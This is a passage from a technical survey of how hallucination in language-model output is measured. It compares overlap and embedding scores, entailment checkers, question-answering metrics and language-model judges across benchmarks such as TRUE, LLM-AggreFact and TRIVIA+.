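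They also had a translation system produce several candidates for each German sentence and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. The chosen translations averaged 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in a 2019 competition. Many of the outputs chosen in such searches scored average or worse on reference-based metrics. No people judged these outputs, so how much quality was lost is uncertain. People did judge the results in the experiment by Dale and colleagues, where choosing among ten candidates with COMET-QE reduced hallucinations. Source-based scores can therefore help in choosing an output, but once a system has optimised a score, a high value is no longer independent evidence that the output is good.

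The scores can also favour copying. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compares FactCC and DAE, two entailment models trained to judge summaries against their articles, with density. Density is the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article, so it can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

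On CNN/DailyMail summaries, FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings of faithfulness and 0.59 with density, a measure of how much text is copied from the source. DAE had correlations of 0.38 and 0.76. These numbers alone don't prove that the models rely on copying. Copied text is usually more faithful, so a good metric should correlate somewhat with density, and noise in the human ratings lowers only the correlation with those ratings.

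Their ranking test is more convincing. For every pair among 16 summarisation systems, they checked whether a metric ranked the two systems in the same order as people's faithfulness ratings. They then repeated the test within a smaller group of systems that copied relatively little and had faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5.

| Metric | All pairs | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
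|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Entailment model trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Across all pairs, neither trained model beat a simple measure of copying. In the smaller group, where differences in copying are a poor guide to faithfulness, both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The exact percentages are uncertain because the group has few systems and their ratings are close together.

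For the last row, Durmus and colleagues trained an entailment model with an added component, which was trained to predict density from the model's internal representation of the text. They trained the model to recognise errors while making that prediction fail. The model's correlation with density was 0.28. Without the added component, the same model ranked only 28% of pairs correctly in the smaller group, so the improvement came from discouraging the use of copying, not from a better base model.

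Copying was an equally strong shortcut in dialogue. On replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, density and the share of a reply's words found in the passage both correlated better with human judgements of support than an entailment model built for the task. The model's scores correlated more strongly with density (0.51) than with the human judgements (0.37).

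## Question answering with large language models: overlap and embedding scores as tests of truth

A chatbot that answers from memory has no source text to check against, but test questions usually come with a gold answer, a short reference such as "1813". Researchers who build hallucination detectors need to know which of a model's answers are wrong, and reading thousands of answers takes a long time. Many therefore compute ROUGE-L F1 between each answer and the gold answer, and label the answer hallucinated if the score is below 0.3. They then evaluate their detectors against these labels instead of human annotations, so ROUGE's labeling errors affect every AUROC in the study.

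### The 0.3 rule

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used this rule to test semantic entropy, their detector that groups sampled answers by meaning. If p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c,

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 when the two Paris answers are counted as one meaning.

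Kuhn and colleagues checked the 0.3 rule by hand on 200 answers from each of two datasets. It matched human judgment on 96% of answers to TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 89% of answers to CoQA, which has conversations about a passage. They also tried other rules, including exact matching. On TriviaQA, exact matching lowered the model's measured accuracy from 51% to 39%, but the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed at 0.83. The choice of rule mattered more on CoQA, where exact matching lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67 and cut semantic entropy's lead over a simpler entropy score from 0.014 to 0.002.

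The rule was reasonable for that study. The study used OPT, an older model without chat training, and the TriviaQA prompt contained ten questions with answers of a few words each, so OPT also answered in a few words. The rule fails when a model answers in full sentences, as chatbots often do.

### Why long correct answers fail

Suppose the gold answer has m words, and a correct answer of n words contains all of them in order. The longest common subsequence is then m words long, so

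ROUGE-L F1 = 2m / (n + m)

An answer can reach 0.3 only if it has at most about 5.7 times as many words as the gold answer. If the gold answer is a single word, a correct answer of six or more words counts as a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of three kinds of error. The table adds the ROUGE-L scores, calculated from the formula.

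| Gold answer | Model's answer | Is it right? | ROUGE-L F1 | Label under the 0.3 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | yes | 0.15 | hallucinated |
| Relief (something a topographic map shows) | Elevation | yes | 0 | hallucinated |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | no | 0.50 | correct |

In the third case, one word is wrong in an otherwise matching text, as in output C, the sentence in which the bridge was opened. But Janiak and colleagues report that the first kind of error is the most common. In one set of Mistral's answers, those longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were true.

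### A check against human labels

Janiak and colleagues had the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer about 11,600 questions from the datasets TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches. They labelled every answer twice, once with the 0.3 rule and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The judge received the question, the gold answer and the model's answer, and both refusals and wrong answers counted as hallucinations.

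Three volunteers then labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, with good agreement (kappa 0.80). The counts can be worked out from the published rates, because only one set of whole numbers for 200 answers fits them.

| Source of the label | Hallucinations flagged, of 70 | Good answers flagged, of 130 | Precision | Recall | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 67 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
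| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 24 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

ROUGE and the judge missed equally few hallucinations, but ROUGE wrongly flagged 77% of the good answers, compared with 18% for the judge.

Janiak and colleagues deliberately chose a sample with many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. An appendix describes the sample as consisting of such conflicts, but that can't be right. If the two disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would flag each hallucination, and their recalls would add up to 1. The recalls add up to 1.91, so the two must have agreed in flagging at least 64 of the 70 hallucinations.

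Even so, the selection probably makes ROUGE look worse than it would on a random sample. When Mistral answered NQ-Open without example answers in its prompt, ROUGE flagged 92.2% of the answers and the judge flagged 61.0%. If the judge were always right, up to 66% of ROUGE's flags could be correct, compared with 40% in the human study.

By the same figures, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. Putting five short example answers in the prompt brought the two measures closer, to 20.9% and 35.8%. Llama followed the examples more closely, and its figures were 28.1% and 29.2%. The 0.3 rule can therefore estimate accuracy fairly well for one model and very badly for another on the same questions.

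### How the labels favour detectors of length

The next table gives AUROC for several detectors on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, generated without example answers in the prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's words are, given the probabilities the model assigned to them. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations vary across ten sampled answers, and eRank measures how spread out they are within one answer.

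| Detector | With ROUGE labels | With the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, the best detector measures only the length of the answer. The 0.3 rule marks most long answers as wrong, so any score that rises with length predicts the labels well, even if it is unrelated to truth. On Mistral's answers, Eigenscore had a correlation of 0.89 with length, and eRank had 0.80. With the judge's labels, the top and bottom of the table nearly swap, and semantic entropy moves from last place to first.

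Janiak and colleagues report that detectors lose up to 45.9% of their performance when the judge's labels replace ROUGE's. The 45.9% figure is for perplexity, whose score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and it comes from dividing the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, the method used in another table of the same paper, gives a drop of about 31%. Neither percentage accounts for guessing, which scores 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

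That was the largest drop in 36 comparisons, and some scores rose. Averaged over the three datasets, semantic entropy on Llama's answers went from 0.751 to 0.760, and perplexity from 0.715 to 0.725. The paper also reports larger drops in the area under the precision-recall curve, but these are hard to interpret because the score for guessing also changes with the labels. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, that score falls from about 0.92 to 0.61 because the judge marks fewer answers as hallucinations.

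Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, without adding any content, to show how easily length distorts the results. On NQ-Open, AUROC with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. For example, if the gold answer is "1813", the answer "It was 1813" has a ROUGE-L of 0.50 and counts as correct. Written twice, it has a ROUGE-L of 0.29 and counts as a hallucination, although it is just as true.

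### Answer length as a baseline

Answer length is still somewhat predictive when the judge supplies the labels. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy scored 0.773 and 0.732, and Eigenscore 0.747 and 0.694. A new detector should at least beat average length, which takes almost no computation once the answers exist.

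Whether answer length signals an error depends on the prompt. When Janiak and colleagues asked for answers as brief as possible, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones, but the average lengths were nearly identical when they asked for detailed answers. The researchers suggest that the model follows an instruction to be brief more reliably when it is confident. If so, length indicates uncertainty only where the model could give a short answer, and it would be useless on a set of long explanations.

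Accuracy also fell, from 70% with the briefest prompt to 60% with the most detailed one. The main text treats this as evidence that length contributes to hallucination, while an appendix argues that length is only a by-product of other causes. The experiment can't show which is right, because a longer answer also contains more statements that the judge could mark as wrong.

### Overlap against embeddings when there is a gold answer

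Because the judge's labels matched human judgments much better than ROUGE did, Janiak and colleagues used them to compare ROUGE with other metrics, including BERTScore, the entailment-based SummaC and the trained evaluator UniEval. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three datasets.

| Metric | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, with examples | Mistral, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
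| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.921 | 0.878 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.706 | 0.933 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.627 |

ROUGE beat BERTScore in all four settings, by 0.07 to 0.11, probably because a gold answer is often a name or a date. An answer is probably right if it contains the same name and probably wrong if it contains a different one, but embeddings give partial credit for any name of the same kind. That leniency is useful for paraphrased sentences, but here it raises the scores of wrong answers. BLEU did badly because a gold answer of one to three words contains no 4-gram.

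An AUROC of 0.88 means that ROUGE ranks answers in roughly the right order, so much of the 0.3 rule's error comes from applying one fixed cut-off to answers of very different lengths. Using recall instead of F1 would give the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* a perfect score, because it contains the whole gold answer, but an answer that hedged between 1811 and 1813 would also get a perfect score.

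The judge's labels are imperfect too. In the human study, 24 of its 91 flags were wrong, so the exact gaps between metrics are uncertain.

### Which labels detector studies use in 2026

ROUGE labels remain in use, but some researchers have dropped them. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, propose a detector that finds the two neighbouring words in which the model had the least confidence. If qₖ is the average probability of the tokens in word k,

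suspicion = −log [ minₖ (qₖ + qₖ₊₁)/2 ]

Most of the question-answering tests use two separate rules to label each answer. The first accepts an answer if its ROUGE-L score against a gold answer is at least 0.5, and the second accepts it if the similarity between the two answers' sentence embeddings is at least 0.9. Over 16 combinations of model and dataset, the detector's average AUROC was 0.787 with the ROUGE labels and 0.799 with the embedding labels.

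This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the two rules may share a weakness. When the gold answer is one word, a long, correct sentence can have both a low ROUGE-L and an embedding quite far from the gold answer's. On 899 responses that people had labelled, the detector's AUROC was only 0.587. These responses also include summaries and descriptions of data, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests caution about the higher figures.

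Other studies have made different choices:

- *DRIFT* (2026) rejects string matching as unreliable and has GPT-4o compare each answer with the gold answer, at a higher cost.
- Sankalpana and colleagues, who measure the entropy of a network of sampled answers, compare the model's answer with the gold answer but do not state what counts as a match.
- Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, matches answers from four small models with gold answers.

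By Cherif's labels, the models hallucinated on 2.5% of multiple-choice science questions and 93% of questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA questions are certainly harder, but the labelling may account for part of the gap, because a multiple-choice answer is easier to match than a sentence. A language-model judge had an AUROC of just 0.51 on these labels, even after Cherif reversed its scores because they were inversely related to the labels. This result is weak evidence against judges because the labels are so uncertain.

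Overlap has also done well as a detector. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) includes a simple baseline that compares the n-grams of an answer with those of other answers sampled from the same model. On TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.2-3B, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.691 for semantic entropy. However, only 12 of the 200 answers counted as correct, so the ranking could easily change with another sample. This 6% accuracy is also suspiciously low, because Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from the same family, scored at least 59% on TriviaQA in the study by Janiak and colleagues. The difference may reflect the labels as well as the model.

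### Answers based on retrieved passages

Many chatbots search for relevant passages before they answer. These passages are the source, so a detector can check the answer against them without a gold answer. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how well embeddings do this, using the average of three scores:

- one minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any retrieved passage
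- one minus the entailment probability of the answer's least supported sentence
- the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the passages

Sinha set the threshold with conformal prediction, which guarantees a chosen recall. The method sorts the scores of n known hallucinations from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position ⌈(n + 1)α⌉, where α is the share of hallucinations the user is willing to miss. With 600 hallucinations and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 31st lowest score, so 30 of the 600 fall below it. If new hallucinations resemble the old ones, the detector will catch at least 95% of them on average, a share Sinha calls coverage. The guarantee doesn't limit how many good answers are flagged, so a detector that flagged everything would also meet it.

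| Dataset | Where the false texts come from | Coverage | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions on the same topic | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, instructed to write false answers | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | ordinary responses from six models, with the errors marked word by word | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | the GPT-3 biographies that Manakul and colleagues labelled | 96.5% | 50% |

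The swapped answers are an easy test, like the randomly paired sentences that Martindale and colleagues used for translation. The scores of good and bad answers did not overlap. The other three datasets are harder because a false answer can share its topic and most of its wording with the passage.

RAGTruth is the best evidence about ordinary use, because its errors arose while models were answering questions, summarising text or describing data. The false positive rate of 87.7% is only slightly better than guessing, since a detector that flagged 94.5% of responses at random would have one of 94.5%. The rate was similar for each task, between 85% and 90%.

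The WikiBio figure is much less certain. About 92% of its 238 biographies contain hallucinations, so only roughly 20 are free of them. With so few, a false positive rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%. Flagging every biography would be as accurate as using the detector, which has an accuracy of 91.6%.

In Sinha's printed averages, hallucinated texts have a higher suspicion score than good texts on both datasets, at 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. The gap is smaller on HaluEval, but it does not reverse. This contradicts Sinha's report that the direction of the scores reverses between the two datasets.

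The supposed reversal is part of a larger argument that embeddings will become less useful as models improve, because better models make more plausible mistakes. The idea is reasonable, but comparing GPT-3's biographies with ChatGPT's deliberate falsehoods is a poor test of it, because both the tasks and the origin of the errors differ. RAGTruth allows a fairer comparison, in which the false positive rate barely varied by model: 89% for OpenAI's models, 88% for Mistral and 86% for Llama-2.

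### How HaluEval's false answers were made

ChatGPT produced most of HaluEval's errors on instruction, not while trying to answer correctly, though Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. *HaluEval* (2023) describes a two-step method called sampling-then-filtering, in which ChatGPT follows detailed instructions for writing a hallucinated answer and a filter then selects among the results. According to *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), the benchmark has 30,000 of these machine-made examples and 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled. The pairs of false and correct answers that Sinha used come from the machine-made part.

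*HaluEval* warns that its false texts look highly similar to the true ones, which makes them a demanding test of whether a metric can tell a plausible falsehood from the truth. They are not a representative sample of a chatbot's errors, however, and the falsehoods ChatGPT wrote to order may contain patterns that natural errors lack.

Sinha compared several other detectors on these answers.

| Detector | Coverage | False positive rate |
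|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| BGE reranker, which reads both texts together | 94.9% | 99% |
| Two entailment models combined | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The judge's 7% false positive rate is not directly comparable with the other rates, because the judge missed a third of the hallucinations. Sinha therefore estimated the embedding-based detector's false positive rate at the same 67% coverage and got about 78%. The judge's rate is far lower at equal coverage, but its rate at 95% coverage is unknown. At 67% coverage, the embedding-based detector was also worse than guessing, since flagging 67% of all answers at random would wrongly flag only 67% of the good ones.

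Sinha concludes from these results that reasoning can solve the task but semantic similarity can't. The combined entailment models weaken this conclusion, since they avoided 43% of the false alarms while catching nearly as many hallucinations as the embeddings did. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) weakens it further by reporting that a DeBERTa classifier fine-tuned on HaluEval reached an AUROC of 0.977 on 4,500 test examples without written reasoning.

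Embedding similarity has also worked on HaluEval. In Kulkarni and colleagues' study, the version of BERTScore that compares an answer with its source passage scored 0.83 on HaluEval's questions, where guessing would score 0.50. The requirement of 95% coverage explains only part of the conflict with Sinha's result, because Sinha's detector also failed at 67%. The comparison method may matter more. BERTScore matches tokens individually, whereas a single embedding for a whole passage can obscure the one name or date that determines whether an answer is right.

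Length may also affect these results. Janiak and colleagues found that HaluEval's false answers tend to be longer than its true ones. A fine-tuned classifier could learn this difference without learning to check facts. A long false answer could also resemble the passage more closely than a short true one because it repeats more of the passage. Comparing true and false answers of equal length would show how much each result depends on length.

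## Entailment models, question answering and language-model judges

Entailment models, question-answering metrics and language-model judges test more directly than similarity scores whether the source backs up the output.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the hypothesis is to follow from the premise, contradict it, or do neither. To test faithfulness, metrics use the source as the premise and the output, or one sentence of it, as the hypothesis. Most metrics use only the probability that the hypothesis follows, so an invented detail scores low whether the source contradicts it or never mentions it.

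This should sort the bridge outputs correctly. Output C, in which the bridge was opened, contradicts the source, and the source leaves open whether the staff were friendly (B), so both should score low. The paraphrase (A) should score high, though a strict model could score it lower because "flooding shut the bridge" gives a cause where "after the flood" gives only a time. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) grades such cases on a seven-step scale from contradicted to explicitly supported, with a separate step for statements the source supports only implicitly.

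Long sources are harder. SummaC, one of 12 metrics compared in *TRUE* (2022), splits both texts into sentences. It computes the probability P that each source sentence s entails each output sentence t, keeps the best source sentence for each t, and averages over the |Y| sentences of the output:

score = (1/|Y|) Σₜ maxₛ P(s entails t)

Averaging sentence scores can hide an error. If nine sentences of a summary score 0.95 and one false sentence scores 0.05, the summary still gets 0.86. Taking the lowest sentence score instead would give 0.05, but *TRUE* warns that this would also reject more good outputs.

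Checking a claim against only the best source sentence is unreliable when the claim depends on two sentences. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), one speaker in an interview says that airlines will call weather and labour problems beyond their control. Another replies that he understands this about the weather but not about labour. A summary wrongly describes experts as disagreeing with the airlines on both, and a checker can detect the error only by combining the two remarks.

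MiniCheck trained small models to check whether a document supports a claim. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, and then a document containing all such pairs. Leaving out one sentence gave a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. The training data combined 14,000 synthetic examples, made this way and by a related method, with 21,000 from an older entailment collection.

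Many checkers still have to cut long documents into pieces. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, ran a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on whole documents and again on pieces of about 500 tokens. It accepted claims 6% less often on average when the documents were cut into pieces. When no single piece contained all the 2-grams that a claim shared with the document, more than 10% of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets.

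A summary can pass an entailment test by copying the article's first sentence, since every sentence entails itself. This is a common objection to entailment, but such a summary is faithful, and a developer also needs a measure of coverage. A greater concern is that some entailment models score copied text higher even among faithful outputs, as FactCC and DAE did when the systems being compared copied little.

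### Generating and answering questions

FEQA, the question-answering metric of Durmus and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Mask a name or noun phrase in the output and treat it as the expected answer.
2. Generate a question that has this answer.
3. Have a reading-comprehension model answer the question from the source.
4. Compare the two answers, and combine the results for all the questions.

One system summarised an article about the world's oldest person as "has died on March 5, 1898", which was her date of birth. A question-answering metric should detect the error by generating a question about when she died and not getting that date as the answer from the article. But the article gives no exact date of death, so a weak reading model might return the birth date, and the metric would miss the error.

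This method can miss the false verb in output C. The output's noun phrases are "the bridge", "monday" and "the flood", so a typical question would be "What was opened on Monday after the flood?" A reading model that fails to detect the false verb will answer "the bridge", which matches. The metric would catch a wrong day much more easily than a wrong verb. For a question about what shut the bridge, the answer from output A is "flooding" and the answer from the source is "the flood". Comparing these answers by their words gives no match, which is why Q², a later metric, compares answers with an entailment model.

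Mistakes also accumulate along the chain. If question generation, answering and comparison are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right only 86% of the time. Q² reduces these mistakes by first answering each question from the output and dropping the question if the answer differs too much from the masked phrase. Averaging over many questions evens out random mistakes, but it also dilutes real errors in the output. For example, one summary changed claims that the French politician François Fillon's wife was paid for fake work into claims that she worked illegally. Q² gave the summary a high score because most of the questions had the same answer in both texts.

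### Language-model judges

A language-model judge receives the source, the output and written instructions in one prompt and returns a verdict, often with reasons. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A capable judge should flag output C under this rule, since it can compare the verbs directly.

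Some systems have a language model split the output into short claims and check each one. Output C would become three claims: that the bridge was opened, that this was on Monday, and that it came after the flood. Splitting shows the user where the error is, but it requires many more checks. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents would take 130 to 205 checks per biography.

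Splitting barely improves accuracy. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on the MiniCheck benchmark from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost. In tests by Si and colleagues, GPT-5.2's score fell from 86.1 to 85.9 with splitting.

### From TRUE to LLM-AggreFact

*TRUE* put 11 existing datasets into one format, in which each example is a source, an output and a yes-or-no label for whether the output is consistent with the source. The datasets cover summaries, dialogue, fact checking and paraphrases. Every metric, including ROUGE and BERTScore, compared the output with the source. The table gives AUROC. The average leaves out the two fact-checking datasets because SummaC's training data overlapped with them.

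| Metric | Average of nine datasets | XSum summaries | Word-swap paraphrases | Begin dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, 11 billion parameters | 0.815 | 0.779 | 0.864 | 0.826 |
| SummaC | 0.814 | 0.713 | 0.882 | 0.820 |
| Q² | 0.807 | 0.687 | 0.897 | 0.797 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.714 | 0.628 | 0.775 | 0.879 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.692 | 0.475 | 0.822 | 0.864 |
| Entailment model, SummaC and Q² averaged | 0.860 | 0.766 | 0.912 | 0.862 |

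The entailment and question-answering metrics score about 0.1 higher on average, and combining them helps further because they make different mistakes. ROUGE-L does no better than guessing on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled. An entailment model had earlier correlated best with human judgements on those summaries.

Similarity measures perform best on the Begin dialogues. Faithful responses there had an average ROUGE-L of 0.47 with the source passage, compared with 0.16 for unfaithful ones, so word overlap is nearly enough to tell them apart. This seems to conflict with the results of Kulkarni and colleagues, who found that BERTScore did no better on the Begin collection than flagging every response as unfaithful. The Begin data in *TRUE* contains only 836 responses from two systems, so the choice of systems may explain the difference.

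The word-swap column is closest to output C. Many of its false paraphrases exchange two names, such as the producer and the drummer of a record. A score that counts shared words in any order gets 0.511 on this column. ROUGE-L gets 0.822, higher than BERTScore, presumably because a swap breaks up the longest common subsequence. ROUGE-L would not have this advantage with "closed" and "opened", because the word order stays the same.

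Some of the metrics' apparent mistakes were labelling errors. TRUE re-examined 80 examples that all three leading metrics had got wrong and found that 35 were mislabelled, compared with 10 of 100 random examples. Real failures included small distortions, such as calling "philately" a French word when the source describes it as the English version of one. The metrics also wrongly flagged remarks like "I've never heard of stamps", which need no support from a source.

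*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims written mostly by newer language models. It combines ten human-labelled datasets, has about 13,000 claims in its test set, and includes answers based on retrieved passages. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing scores 50%.

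GPT-4 scored 75.3%, and the best MiniCheck model, which has 770 million parameters, scored 74.7%. SummaC scored 67.9%, and QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, scored 66.5%. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model from the TRUE researchers fell to 61.0%. The fixed threshold of 0.5 may explain part of the drop, but the MiniCheck researchers got broadly similar results when they tuned thresholds for each dataset. Training on claims that combine several facts evidently mattered more than size. On an expanded version of the benchmark, *HalluGuard* (2025) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.2% and GPT-4o at 75.9%.

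### Newer judges and newer benchmarks

An earlier group found that 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and HoVer (a set of claims that require multi-step reasoning) were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled. Si and colleagues used that group's cleaned version to compare newer models with FaithLens, their own 8-billion-parameter checker. The scores below are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for faithful claims and the F1 for hallucinated ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

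| Checker | Average of 12 datasets | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 86.8 | 76.8 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 62.3 | 74.9 |
| AlignScore, a smaller trained checker | 75.6 | 45.7 | 68.0 |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, and nearly 26 points higher on the CNN/DailyMail summaries, which copy heavily from the article. Errors there are often a few wrong words in copied text, as in output C but within a longer summary. Conclusions about judges that were drawn from GPT-4o therefore no longer hold for this kind of error. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on the heavily reworded XSum summaries. All these scores may also be higher than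 they would be in ordinary use, because the test data excludes ambiguous cases.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, set out what a good benchmark should provide:

- hallucinations that arose naturally, not ones that someone requested or inserted
- test labels that people have verified
- long sources
- training labels with realistic mistakes, because developers seldom have perfect ones
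- both contradictions of the source and unsupported additions
- outputs from several language models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 existing benchmarks they examined had all seven. Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers from three language models to questions with supplied passages. The passages average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Up to six annotators labelled each sentence, and an answer counts as hallucinated if any of its sentences contradicts or goes beyond the passage. Even trained annotators were individually right only about 77% of the time.

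Natural errors were much harder to detect than those written on request. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, for which ChatGPT was asked to write false answers, but only 0.663 on TRIVIA+, which contains natural errors. The best detector on TRIVIA+ was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge with a plain prompt, with an F1 of 0.694. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.52, since 35% of the answers are hallucinated. The judge detected 82% of the hallucinations, but its precision of 60% implies that it also flagged about 29% of the answers that were not hallucinated.

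Every detector did worse on long passages. The judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on passages under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. Gains on LLM-AggreFact since then suggest that a current judge would do better, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

### How instructions change a judge's verdicts

Tests with language-model judges from 2026 show that the judge's instructions can matter more than the choice between two strong models. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had three small models answer 300 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second, who labelled 300 of them, agreed well with the first (kappa 0.81).

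The judges all compared the answers with short gold answers, but their instructions differed. The faithfulness instructions target anything the gold answer does not support. The correctness instructions distinguish information absent from the gold answer from information that contradicts it or is false. The table sums the published error counts for the three models and averages their kappas. ROUGE-L and BERTScore used thresholds chosen on other parts of the data.

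| Method | Good answers flagged, of 499 | Hallucinations missed, of 401 | Kappa with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness instructions | 381 | 4 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness instructions | 76 | 47 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness instructions | 84 | 43 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness instructions | 54 | 58 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore | 146 | 123 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 | 0.40 |
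| Entailment model | 468 | 6 | 0.04 |

GPT-5.4 applied the faithfulness instructions strictly and rejected three-quarters of the correct answers, apparently mostly because they added true details. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar verdicts under both sets of instructions. This isn't evidence that GPT-5.4 is the weaker judge, since it was arguably following its instructions more closely. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the added details from a set of answers, the false positive rate under the faithfulness instructions fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, changing only the layout of the instructions made no detectable difference.

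Word overlap and embedding similarity tie here but make different errors. ROUGE-L missed nearly half of the hallucinations, while BERTScore wrongly flagged more than twice as many good answers as ROUGE-L did. The best ROUGE-L thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3. The entailment model did badly because its premise was only the gold answer, and an answer such as "1813" entails almost no full sentence. If the premise were a complete source, strict entailment would often be the right criterion.

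Judges have other known biases. When they compare two outputs, they often favour the one that comes first in the prompt, and they tend to prefer longer answers and text from their own model family. Running each comparison in both orders reduces the order bias, and using a judge from another family reduces the preference for its own family's text. Order matters less for faithfulness, where the judge usually checks one output against its source. Small judges can also miss many hallucinations, whichever model wrote them. Under the correctness instructions, Llama-3-8B missed 63% of its own hallucinations and 76% of Mistral-7B's.

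A judge can appear much more accurate than it is if another judge supplied the labels. Chen and colleagues tested a judge whose prompt included three worked examples, and its F1 was 0.692 against human labels but 0.929 against labels from a commercial language model. Detector studies that replace ROUGE labels with a judge's labels avoid the errors caused by answer length, but they may favour detectors that resemble the judge.

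### Equal accuracy, different flags

Two checkers with similar accuracy can flag different outputs. Godbole and Jia compared five checkers on LLM-AggreFact's validation data, which they divided into 14 datasets. GPT-4-turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap between these two checkers by dividing the number of claims both flagged by the number at least one flagged. If each flags 100 claims and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The overlap was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine. Two developers studying the same system's errors may therefore find different ones if they use different checkers.

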